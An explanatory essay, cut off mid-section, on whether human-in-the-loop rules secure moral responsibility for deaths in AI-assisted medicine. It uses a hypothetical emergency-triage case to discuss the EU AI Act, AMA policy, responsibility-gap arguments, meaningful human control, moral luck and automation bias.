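# Human-in-the-loop rules and moral responsibility for life-and-death medical decisions

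## What a human-in-the-loop rule requires and what it is expected to secure

A human-in-the-loop rule is a law, policy or professional code under which a machine's output takes effect only once a person has approved it. Such rules matter more in medicine as the use of AI spreads. In a 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Supporters give several reasons for the rules, including safety, the patient's relationship with a doctor, and responsibility when something goes wrong. They argue that if a patient dies and a doctor or nurse approved the decision, somebody is responsible, whereas perhaps nobody would be if the machine had acted by itself.

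Consider a woman who comes to an emergency department with nausea and discomfort in her left arm. The AI system that the hospital uses to sort arriving patients by urgency ranks her as low priority. A triage nurse sees the ranking on a screen and confirms it. The woman waits eight hours, has a heart attack and dies.

The case adapts one from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a vignette study, in which people judge a short written case whose details the researchers vary at random. Some participants read that the patient died after her eight-hour wait, and others read that a doctor then examined her and prescribed medication. The published version has no nurse. A human-in-the-loop rule puts one between the ranking and the waiting room, and the question is what the nurse's presence changes.

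### Loops, roles and levels of automation

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes an older definition of supervisory control, in which human operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs a process by itself.

In the triage case, the nurse is *in the loop* because the woman goes to the waiting room only after the nurse confirms the software's ranking. The nurse would be *on the loop* if the software placed patients in the queue by itself while she watched the list and could move someone up. People would be *out of the loop* if the queue ran without anyone looking at individual rankings, even if the hospital checked the statistics once a month.

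Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, make similar distinctions based on risk. They want people in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk uses, such as clinical decision support, and on the loop for lower-risk uses. They add a third arrangement, *human in command*, in which people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. In the example, those people would be the managers who bought the software and can switch it off. They also concede that review takes time and can delay decisions in an emergency.

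Everyday usage is looser. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level" of the process, and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. The criticism is fair, because the definition covers both the programmer who set up the system and a nurse who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a shift. Philosophers sometimes ask instead for *meaningful human control*, which a nurse can lack even while in the loop. Such control responds to the relevant human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands the system.

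In a joint decision, the *adviser* recommends and the *decider* has the final say. Here the AI advises and the nurse decides, but the roles can be reversed, with the nurse entering her own impression as one more input and the software making the final ranking. The *level of automation* is how much of the decision the machine carries out. At a low level, the machine might only display the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. At a higher level it proposes a ranking, and at the highest it ranks patients and routes them by itself.

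A rule that gives the nurse the final say specifies who decides but leaves the level of automation fairly open. She is in the loop whether she reads the vital signs and forms her own view or receives a finished ranking with a button to approve it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) call the second arrangement "propose-and-verify". They discuss it mainly for clinical paperwork, where AI drafts and staff sign off, and warn that it can add hidden verification work and turn into passive checking.

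### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

Saying that someone is "responsible" for a death can mean that they helped cause it, deserve blame for it, have to answer for it, or are legally liable for it.

In the example, several things may have kept the woman from seeing a doctor in time: her ranking, the nurse's click, the length of the queue and possibly the design of the screen. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review such events by following the whole path from the patient's data, through the system's output and the user's reading of it, to the outcome and the institution's response. Reviewers would look for where risk came in and assign corrections, such as retraining the model or redesigning the workflow. The review should be "blame-free but not accountability-free", and should not attribute the event wholly to the AI or wholly to the clinician. Reviewers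 could identify every cause this way and still not know whether anyone did wrong.

A person is *blameworthy* if she deserves blame, which usually requires enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of it. She is *answerable* if she owes others an explanation, and perhaps an apology, whether or not she deserves blame. The dead woman's family may ask the nurse why she confirmed the ranking, and "the computer put her last" is a poor reply even if any careful colleague would have confirmed it too. Similarly, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) say in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a patient can reasonably want to know why clinicians followed a system's recommendations when they lacked firm control and knowledge of them.

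*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo a sanction. Habli and colleagues separate it from moral accountability, since each can exist without the other. A hospital may owe compensation for an employee's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. A nurse who confirms rankings without looking at them deserves some blame even if every ranking that night happens to be right and no patient therefore has a claim against her.

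Others besides the nurse could also be held responsible. The hospital bought the software, set the staffing and decided that one click was enough. The developer chose the training data and the threshold at which a patient counts as urgent. Habli and colleagues argue that any assessment of moral accountability should include developers and the safety engineers who must show that the system is acceptably safe. The AI itself is another candidate because it helped to cause the death, but it has no money to compensate the family and no licence that could be revoked.

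People disagree about whether a machine could ever deserve blame. If it cannot, and no human had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame either, the death falls into a *responsibility gap*, where a harm caused through an AI system seems to call for blame but no human can fairly take it. A nurse in the loop may become a *moral crumple zone*, a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over, even though her presence looks like a way to close the gap. Kandikatla and Radeljić, drawing on earlier work, warn that adding humans to the loop can make scapegoats of both clinicians and patients.

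### What the rules demand

The broadest legal text on the subject is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a class that includes much medical AI. Its stated aim, as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", which concerns harm but does not address blame.

Strong and colleagues summarise Article 14 as a demand for oversight measures that enable effective monitoring and intervention. A nurse on the loop could do both, and the article does not require anyone to approve every output. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. The article also requires providers to help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System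 to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the Act sets requirements for traceability, and for monitoring after a product reaches the market, but leaves open how responsibility is divided in a joint decision.

In December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to the hospital in the example. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the duties for high-risk systems just before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* both give the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Which deadline applies to triage software depends on its legal class. Annex III lists systems for triaging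 emergency patients, which suggests 2027. Software that is itself a medical device and needs an outside conformity assessment is covered through the product rules, which suggests 2028.

The World Health Organization comes closer to requiring a person in the loop. Its principle of human autonomy, as quoted in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, holds that "the final decision should remain with humans". The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices, by contrast, include one on the performance of the human-AI team. That principle concerns how well the human and the AI work together and does not address which of them should be responsible for the work.

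American states have moved both toward and away from requiring human review. Texas's SB 815 requires a qualified human reviewer when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The statute concerns payment, so it would not apply to the nurse's ranking. Utah has a pilot of autonomous prescribing by AI, according to AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, which also includes the association's own policy that a physician makes the final decision.

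AMA policy is not law, though it shapes what the association lobbies for. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policy that treats AI as an assistive tool and physician oversight as essential whenever AI plays a part in patient care. According to the Texas Medical Association, the policy requires clinical AI tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, and it requires their makers to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. One supporter quoted by the Texas association feared that autonomous agents would break down the patient-physician relationship, a reason for the rule that has little to do with who takes the blame. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that a framework followed in August, calling for doctors to remain central to patient care and for humans to stay in the loop.

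In October the AMA put forward a framework on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and it also put forward one on liability for clinical AI. *AMA* (Bruce, 2026), an article for Becker's Hospital Review, gives the principle behind the agentic framework, which is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. In November the AMA declared that AI can augment physicians but that nobody should call it a doctor, and it distinguished a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reported a corresponding new policy that an AI system cannot hold a physician's licence.

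These positions are hard to reconcile. If a system can earn clinical authority through evidence, the case for giving physicians the final say depends on how well machines currently perform, and it weakens as they improve. A refusal to license any AI, however well it performs, needs a different justification, and accountability is an obvious candidate.

### What people expect the human to provide

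*Society-in-the-Loop* is an early paper that plainly states what people hope to gain from having a human in the loop. They can trust that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and therefore has an incentive to keep mistakes few. The paper also says that the idea seems to promise more, as though putting an expert in the loop solved the whole problem of regulation.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* describes an ethical commitment in medicine to keeping both authority and accountability with the clinical expert. Habli and colleagues say that moral accountability benefits patients because it helps prevent professional complacency and underpins their trust in the clinician.

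Some doctors are willing to take responsibility when they use AI in diagnosis. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm, conducted between February and April 2024, about AI that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One physician wanted the AI's output to arrive in the doctor's inbox like a laboratory result and to be valid only after a physician had weighed it against the rest of the clinical picture and signed it. Whoever signed would then be responsible if the diagnosis proved wrong. Another thought that the end-user becomes responsible "in some ways", while developers are accountable for making sure the system works properly. This physician would accept the accountability after reaching an agreement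 with the patient.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common either view is. The first four physicians referred the other eight, and none of the twelve had used such a system in practice, so they could only describe the burden they anticipated. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that if the software produces many alerts and risk estimates, physicians could become formally responsible for information that is difficult to verify or act on.

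Strong and colleagues searched the literature from January 2015 to October 2025, found 17,463 records and kept 140 empirical studies of people and AI working together in healthcare. Accountability came up in 27 of them. Thirteen papers, about half of those 27 and fewer than one in ten of all 140, held that the clinician remains responsible even where the AI improves performance or efficiency. This was the researchers' position rather than a finding, since the studies rarely tested anything about accountability.

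Some papers in the review justified the clinician's responsibility by the present limits of AI, namely its unreliability and the difficulty of explaining its outputs. This justification holds only as long as those limits do. The difficulty of explaining outputs also complicates it today, because a clinician who cannot tell how a system reached its output is badly placed to judge it. Two papers noted that clinicians kept the responsibility in principle while influence over decisions spread to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design workflows, which the review describes as a mismatch between responsibility and control.

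Across the 140 studies, proposals for making the collaboration safe went beyond having a human in the loop. Eleven papers called for ways to contest or override the AI as part of routine use, and six for a record of when and how it had influenced a decision. Strong and colleagues write that without transparency and well-specified workflows, the clinician's responsibility can become a default legal position that does nothing by itself to prevent predictable failures. In the triage case, the patient could die in the waiting room even though a clinician had signed off.

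The argument that a human in the loop secures responsibility conflates three claims: that the nurse is responsible, that other people hold her responsible, and that she feels responsible. Each needs its own test. Whether she deserves blame, or at least owes the family an answer, depends on what she could have known and done before she pressed the button. The family, her colleagues and a court may blame her more or less than she deserves, and patients' trust depends on their view whether or not it is fair. The incentive to check carefully has to affect her while she is looking at the screen, and it will not if she thinks of the ranking as the computer's responsibility. The three tests can give different results. One nurse may feel guilty for months about a death that nobody could fairly blame on her, while another may confirm the next ranking without a thought even as the hospital's lawyers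 use the log to trace an earlier one to her.

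## When a clinician who acts on AI advice is to blame for a death

Whether the triage nurse deserves blame for the woman's death depends on whether the nurse had control and knowledge, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. Habli and colleagues say the knowledge condition covers both the action and its likely consequences. Someone who lacks either control or knowledge has an excuse.

Loss of control does not excuse a person who lost it through recklessness (knowingly taking a high risk), and ignorance does not excuse a person whose own negligence caused it (failing to take reasonable care, in which case they may never notice the risk). So the nurse cannot clear herself merely by saying she did not know the woman was having a heart attack. The family may ask why she did not know, and whether a careful nurse in her place would have.

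### Control and knowledge when an AI advises

Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to the AI Clinician, a system that researchers at Imperial College London developed for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It uses 48 features of the patient's record to recommend how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give in each four-hour window. When Habli and colleagues wrote, it was a proof of concept that had not yet guided anyone's treatment. The stakes would be high, because more than 40% of patients whose sepsis progresses to septic shock die in hospital.

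Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. If a doctor gives the fluid anyway and the patient dies of it, she has no excuse, because she could have refused and could see why she should. But the system might also recommend a sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug, against usual practice, because it ignores the patient's earlier states. The doctor can still refuse, but she may be unable to tell whether the change reflects a real pattern in the thousands of past cases behind the recommendation.

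Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician who makes the final choice meets both conditions for that choice. They call this only half of the picture, since she cannot change how the system reached its recommendation or be sure that it reflects her intentions. The importance of these limits is easy to overstate. A doctor cannot change how a laboratory machine measures potassium either, and she is still responsible for what she does with the result. Her responsibility depends more on whether she has good grounds for relying on the system and a fair chance of noticing when it fails.

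Giving the clinician that chance takes time, which leads Habli and colleagues to a dilemma. The AI adds little if she forms her own opinion of every case, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and knowledge than before. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expect the same difficulty. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, they write that physicians would have to confirm a diagnosis through their own deliberations unless they were willing to become the machine's "handmaidens". They add that manufacturers worried about liability may design systems to flag anything possibly relevant, which would give doctors more to read.

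Clinicians have a middle course between redoing the AI's work and accepting its advice unchecked. A nurse can notice that a patient is grey and sweating without redoing the whole triage, and she can save her effort for cases where the AI's ranking clashes with what she sees. How often clinicians catch errors this way is an empirical question, but they can do so only if the error leaves a sign they are in a position to notice.

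*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* is stricter about ignorance. It asks whether a radiologist who defers to an opaque system commits what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", in which a person culpably makes her own knowledge worse. Clinicians who adopt such a system lose insight into the basis of a diagnosis, while those who reject it are left with human error and bias. The paper concludes that clinicians will be culpably ignorant of something whichever they choose. This seems too strong, because a clinician is not at fault for being ignorant of something if every option would leave her so. She can still be at fault for choosing the worse ignorance, as can a hospital that buys a tool nobody has tested on patients like its own when a tested one was available.

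*Ethics of AI in Medicine* offers a more workable standard, which makes moral responsibility depend on whether the clinician took sufficient care in applying the system. According to the article, responsibility generally rests with the treating clinician unless the technology had a fault that she could not have foreseen or discovered. This exception matters a great deal because clinicians often cannot foresee or discover the faults of an opaque system.

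### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the clinician has an excuse, one might expect the blame to pass to whoever built or bought the machine. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that sometimes it passes to nobody. His argument has five premises:

1. It is unjust to hold a person responsible for an outcome unless she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
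2. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, which transfers control to the operator. The operator is therefore responsible while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends on training and surroundings as well as on its original program, nobody can fully predict it, and some errors are an unavoidable part of learning.
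4. In a growing number of settings no human can supervise such a machine, because it has better information than its operator or works too fast.
5. People will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. Blaming someone anyway would be unjust, so he calls for changes in moral practice and in law.

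Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, intended for places such as poor rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but did much less to prevent false alarms. The harm Matthias discusses is therefore the distress and expense of a patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer, not a death. He argues that the programmer did the best he could and cannot justly be held responsible. This is a rather weak illustration of lost control, because the designers knew which error they were making more likely and had a good reason for their choice. If nobody is to blame for a false alarm, it is because the designers took a justified risk, as a doctor does when she orders an uncomfortable test that turns out to be unnecessary.

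In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He dismisses this "trivial solution" because the machine is meant for places without an expert, and adds that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. A human-in-the-loop rule prescribes this same solution. In the triage case, the hospital has a nurse, so his premise about supervision is false if it means that no qualified person is present. It may still be true in the sense that matters, because a nurse who has less information than the software, or only a few seconds for each patient, cannot properly supervise it.

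Robert Sparrow made a parallel argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, humanitarian law requires that someone can always justly be held responsible for deaths in war, so armies must not use autonomous weapons if these leave nobody responsible. Sparrow thus concludes from the gap that the weapons should be prohibited, while Matthias assumes that the machines will stay. Extending the prohibition to hospitals would require the further premise that somebody must be to blame whenever a patient dies. Medicine has no such principle, since patients die of their diseases, and of the known risks of good treatment, without anyone having done wrong.

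### Which premises the critics attack

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, disputes Matthias's quick inference that nobody is responsible for a learning machine because nobody can predict it. He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, because she could foresee that there might be an accident even though she could not foresee this one.

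Königs takes a more cautious position than those who deny that responsibility gaps exist, though he is often grouped with them. He defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does because the system is autonomous. He argues that there is no gap where harm results from negligence, recklessness or malice. Those who believe in gaps must therefore say what conduct would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but is blameless with an autonomous system, and he thinks they have not done so.

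Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, whom Königs discusses, go further and deny that responsibility gaps arise. They too hold that careless use of autonomous systems is blameworthy. By their definition, a gap exists only if it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible. If the developer, the hospital and the nurse all took proper care and the patient still died, it is hard to see why blaming someone would be appropriate, so such a death would leave no gap.

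The triage case offers an answer to Königs's challenge. Suppose the nurse works from a paper chart that gives points for each symptom, and someone has added the points up wrongly. A nurse who signs the chart without noticing is careless, because the mistake is visible. If opaque software makes an equally serious mistake, the same nurse may look just as hard, find nothing and sign. The nurse is then not to blame, even though the conduct is the same. Königs might reply that this difference comes from the system's opacity, since the system never acted by itself and a human had to approve its ranking. That seems right, but it suggests that his definition is too narrow for medicine. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This division fits the nurse's case, because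 the nurse has a working override button but lacks the knowledge to use it well.

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they occur, should not worry us much, and he tries to dispel the fear, among others, that they would encourage harmful behaviour. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap is undesirable by nature, and that a gap which troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity which bothers nobody. This settles how to use the word "gap", but it does not show that a death for which nobody deserves blame is worse than the same death when somebody does.

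Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects Matthias's claim that learning machines create a gap in responsibility. Some writers would stop or drastically scale back the use of AI because of this gap, and others hope to bridge it, but both groups assume that the technology creates one. Tigard's reply is most persuasive when a human makes the final decision, because a nurse who confirms the AI's advice without looking does wrong in a familiar way, and we can blame her without a new theory of responsibility. The reply is less persuasive when the nurse looked carefully and saw nothing wrong.

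Another reply concerns how much a person must know to be responsible. Matthias sets aside the statistical fact that a machine nearly always performs well, because it does not guarantee against errors. But medicine relies on such facts. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI with drugs and devices, which clinicians also use on evidence of performance. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) agree that practitioners who follow guidelines are often unsure or ignorant of why an intervention works, but they consider the opacity of AI greater and different in kind. A doctor who does not know why a treatment works can usually find some evidence and explain it to the patient, whereas a black-box system gives neither of them a useful account of how it got from input to output.

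Each side is right about a different piece of knowledge. The nurse may know that the software dangerously underranks one patient in 2,000 (an invented figure) without knowing whether this woman is that patient. Knowing the rate can justify using the software, and it makes the hospital responsible for accepting a known risk, but it does not make the nurse blameworthy for an error she could not identify. The ordinary uncertainty of medicine is therefore a good answer to the claim that nobody can be responsible for relying on an opaque tool, but it is no reason to blame the last person who relied on it.

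There may even be too many responsible people. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that AI raises a serious problem but describes it as an abundance of responsibility. The answer depends largely on whether responsibility means blame or answerability. The nurse who could not see the error may be answerable without being blameworthy. Matthias begins with both senses. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of the dispute to older disagreements about what place reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should have in a theory of responsibility.

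### Tracking and tracing

Having a human make the decision makes it fair to blame her only if the arrangement gives her the right kind of control. The best-known account of that control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons but is meant to apply wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, including healthcare. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process by which she decided responds to reasons and is her own. A severe phobia interferes with the response to reasons, and brainwashing makes the process somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process and require the whole arrangement to meet both conditions.

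Their *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. They explain it with conditionals taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In triage, these would be roughly that if a patient were in immediate danger, the arrangement would move her forward, and if she were not, it would let her wait. Both must hold in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that were rare in the training data. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well until it was shown a husky in the snow. A triage system that had learned to identify heart attacks by chest pain could go wrong in the same way. It would rank most heart patients correctly but give too low a priority to a woman whose symptoms were nausea and discomfort in her left arm.

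Requiring a nurse to confirm this system's ranking of waiting patients helps only if her answer depends on the patient, so that she would refuse to confirm a wrong ranking. If she confirms whatever appears on the screen, the software's ranking is the final decision for every patient, and the arrangement responds to patients' conditions no better than the software did alone.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility.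 The same could happen in the emergency department if the developers knew that their software missed unusual heart attacks but assumed that nurses would catch them, while the nurse knew that she would have to answer for the ranking but had never heard of the weakness. She would be approving a decision made with a system she didn't understand. Veluwenkamp makes the same point about any human in the loop who lacks the information to judge whether a recommendation is correct.

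Approval is not necessary for meaningful control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under such control without anyone nearby in time or place approving each action, as long as the people who use it understand it and use it only where it works properly. In principle, a triage queue that runs by itself could meet both conditions, while a queue with a nurse might meet neither.

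The account leaves open whose reasons the arrangement should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. Veluwenkamp objects that this confuses the reasons that move people with the facts that count in favour of an action. A hospital manager may want the software to keep average waiting times below a target, but the fact that counts is the woman's failing heart, and Veluwenkamp thinks the system must respond to facts like this. His version is the better guide for designing triage software. The original version also has some use for assigning blame, because the behaviour of software that faithfully serves a manager's bad target can be traced back to the manager.

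### How a second opinion differs

Clinicians relied on other people's judgement long before they relied on software. Suppose an experienced colleague, rather than an AI, examines the woman and says she can wait. The nurse accepts this and the woman dies. Most people would hesitate to blame the nurse, which raises the question of whether advice from an AI is any different.

A colleague is easier to question than an AI system. The nurse can ask him whether he noticed the discomfort in the woman's arm, and he may explain why he discounted it or realise that he missed it. She can also see that he is exhausted, or remember that he is better with fractures than with hearts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can ask whether a subordinate sees why something matters, and the subordinate can answer and adjust. They write that nothing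 guarantees that a conversation with an AI agent will change its underlying dispositions. Current systems can produce a fluent explanation of a ranking on request, but it helps the nurse only if it reflects what produced the ranking.

Colleagues are not transparent either. Matthias observes that people cannot look into one another's heads, and that they use examinations and psychological tests to work around this. A hospital can test software too, and on far more patients than any nurse will ever see, so the nurse may in general have better evidence about the software than about her colleague. But she usually cannot find out whether the software has overlooked something about the patient in front of her. The doctor in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* is in this position. An AI gives her a cancer diagnosis, and she does not know how it reached the diagnosis or how any mistake could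 have been prevented or corrected.

Colleagues who work together may normally assume that the others are doing their part. Verdicchio and Perin call this the *principle of confidence* and extend it to diagnostic AI. A doctor may rely on the system without constantly checking it, but she has a duty to contradict it when there are clear and concrete signs of an error. She also loses her right to rely on it if she uses it for a purpose it isn't certified for. The principle offers the middle course missing from Habli and colleagues' dilemma, and it keeps the clinician from being held responsible for every mistake the system makes.

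Verdicchio and Perin admit several weaknesses. Reliance is fair only if the system is normally reliable, and some systems are not. Other writers they cite object that a doctor will not see the signs of an error unless she examines the output, so if she is allowed not to check, she may be unable to fulfil her duty to contradict the system when it is wrong. The principle also arose among human beings, who can each be responsible for their own part. Their position is also in some tension with their requirement elsewhere that the doctor understand how and why the system reached its conclusion. She could never meet that requirement with a truly opaque system, so she could never fairly rely on one.

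If the colleague examined the woman carelessly, he also deserves blame, whatever the nurse deserves. Software cannot share blame. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot be transferred to a tool that lacks the capacity for ethical judgement. That is a good reason not to let a nurse excuse herself by citing the software's advice, but it does not follow that she inherits the share that the colleague would have had, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided among the people present. She deserves blame for what she did badly. If the software was defective, the developer and the hospital are the natural candidates for further blame. The hospital has particular reason to be careful, because a defect in the software can affect every similar patient until somebody corrects it, whereas a tired colleague misjudges one.

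### Four versions of the nurse's decision

Suppose that the nurse *could see the error*. The screen shows the woman's symptoms beside her low ranking, and the nurse has the time to read them and the training to know that they can mean a heart attack. If she confirms the ranking anyway and the woman dies, the nurse is to blame for the death. She was negligent if she did not read the symptoms. If she read them, suspected a heart attack and still confirmed the ranking, she was reckless, which is worse. The software's good record does not excuse her. It would give her reason to trust the ranking if she knew nothing else about the patient, but she had the symptoms in front of her. The developer may also be to blame for a poor product, but that does not reduce the nurse's blame.

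She might also have been *unable to see it*. Suppose she works remotely, and the intake software's summary leaves out the discomfort in the woman's arm and describes only an upset stomach. She thinks it over and confirms the AI's advice. Her override button gives her control in a thin sense, but she has no reason to use it. She is not to blame, but anyone who knew that the summaries left out symptoms and did not warn her may well be.

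If the nurse never looked at the summary, she was careless. But a careful nurse would have made the same decision, so her carelessness did not cause the patient's death. She deserves blame for how she works, but not for this death. A hospital that checks only its approval log cannot tell her from a colleague who studied the summary and found nothing wrong.

If the nurse *had no time to look*, her click is much better evidence about the department than about her. If a new ranking arrives every fifteen seconds and she cannot slow the queue without delaying other patients, some of them just as ill, she is not to blame for missing what she could have found only by stopping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose cockpit systems leave him "locked in", unable to do what he ought to do. He may still be responsible if he could have checked his working environment beforehand and didn't.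 But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the failure was theirs, they are responsible. The nurse likewise ought to have reported an impossible workload if she had a realistic opportunity. If she did report it and the managers left the staffing as it was, they are to blame for the death. If she had known for months and said nothing, she deserves a little of the blame too.

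Finally, the hospital may have *told her to follow the tool*. If she had no doubts about the ranking, the instruction strengthens her excuse, because the people responsible for choosing the software had vouched for it. If she recognised the signs of a heart attack but confirmed the ranking because the policy required it, she shares the blame. An instruction does not remove the duty to contradict an obvious error, at least when she could have called a doctor at little risk to herself. Fear of dismissal would make her less blameworthy, and a serious enough threat might excuse her completely, as coercion does in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The managers who left her to choose between her job and her patient would then deserve most of the blame.

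The managers could have a respectable defence, however, if they had good evidence that nurses who overrode the software were wrong more often than right, so that a policy of following it saved lives overall. A nurse who felt only vaguely uneasy would then do better to comply. If she complied and the woman died, possibly nobody would be to blame, because the death would be a foreseeable result of a policy that prevented more deaths than it caused. Even so, a good policy would make an exception for strong evidence of an emergency, and managers who forbade every override would need to show that allowing such exceptions would cause more deaths than it prevented.

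### Whether the death itself adds blame

On another night the same nurse confirms the same sort of ranking without reading it, and the patient turns out only to have eaten something bad. Nobody asks her about it. People tend to blame her far more for the night the patient died, although she was equally careless both times. This is a case of moral luck, which occurs when people properly blame or praise someone for something that depended on factors beyond that person's control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 1976. Philosophers disagree about whether moral luck really exists or only seems to.

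Luck can play a large part in whether a careless nurse confirms a dangerous error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software dangerously underranks one patient in 2,000, independently of the others, and that each nurse confirms 200 rankings a shift without looking. After ten shifts, a nurse has confirmed 2,000 rankings. The chance that none of them was a dangerous error is (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000, so about 37% of these nurses would have confirmed no dangerous errors, despite being as careless as the rest.

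The control condition, which says that people deserve blame only for what they control, counts against blaming a careless nurse more because her patient died. She controls whether she reads the screen, but not whether the next patient is having a heart attack, so on this view equally careless nurses deserve equal blame. Applied strictly, though, the condition rules out blame for anything that depends on luck. That may leave nothing to blame her for, since she did not choose her training or the temperament that makes her careless either.

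Those who think the death does matter can point out that the woman's family have a complaint against this nurse in particular. It would be odd to tell them that the nurse had done nothing worse than a colleague who harmed nobody.

Both sides can keep most of their position if they distinguish how much blame a person deserves from what she deserves it for. On this view, the two careless nurses are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk with equally little excuse. But only one of them is to blame for a death, so she alone owes the family an explanation and an apology. The death may prompt someone to look at how she worked and discover her carelessness, but it does not make her more careless.

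By the same reasoning, a patient's death does not make a nurse blameworthy if she examined everything she could and confirmed a ranking that any competent colleague would have confirmed, however clear the warning signs look in hindsight. The reasoning also counts against investigating approvals only after a death, because a hospital that does this will discipline the careless nurses whose patients happened to die and leave other careless nurses confirming rankings they have not read.

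## Whether the clinician in the loop can catch the machine's error

A nurse who confirms a dangerous ranking has a strong excuse if any competent colleague would have confirmed it too. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how competent clinicians respond to wrong advice from a machine. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites early studies in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Having a physician review the advice therefore helped, but it was far from a reliable safeguard.

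### How a machine's advice weakens the check on it

Suppose the woman's low ranking is already on the screen when the nurse first looks at her. The ranking acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little when forming their own view. The nurse reads "nausea" and thinks of a stomach upset, because that would explain the ranking. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confirmation bias toward whatever the system showed first. People then think less hard and are more likely to adopt the recommendation than to question it.

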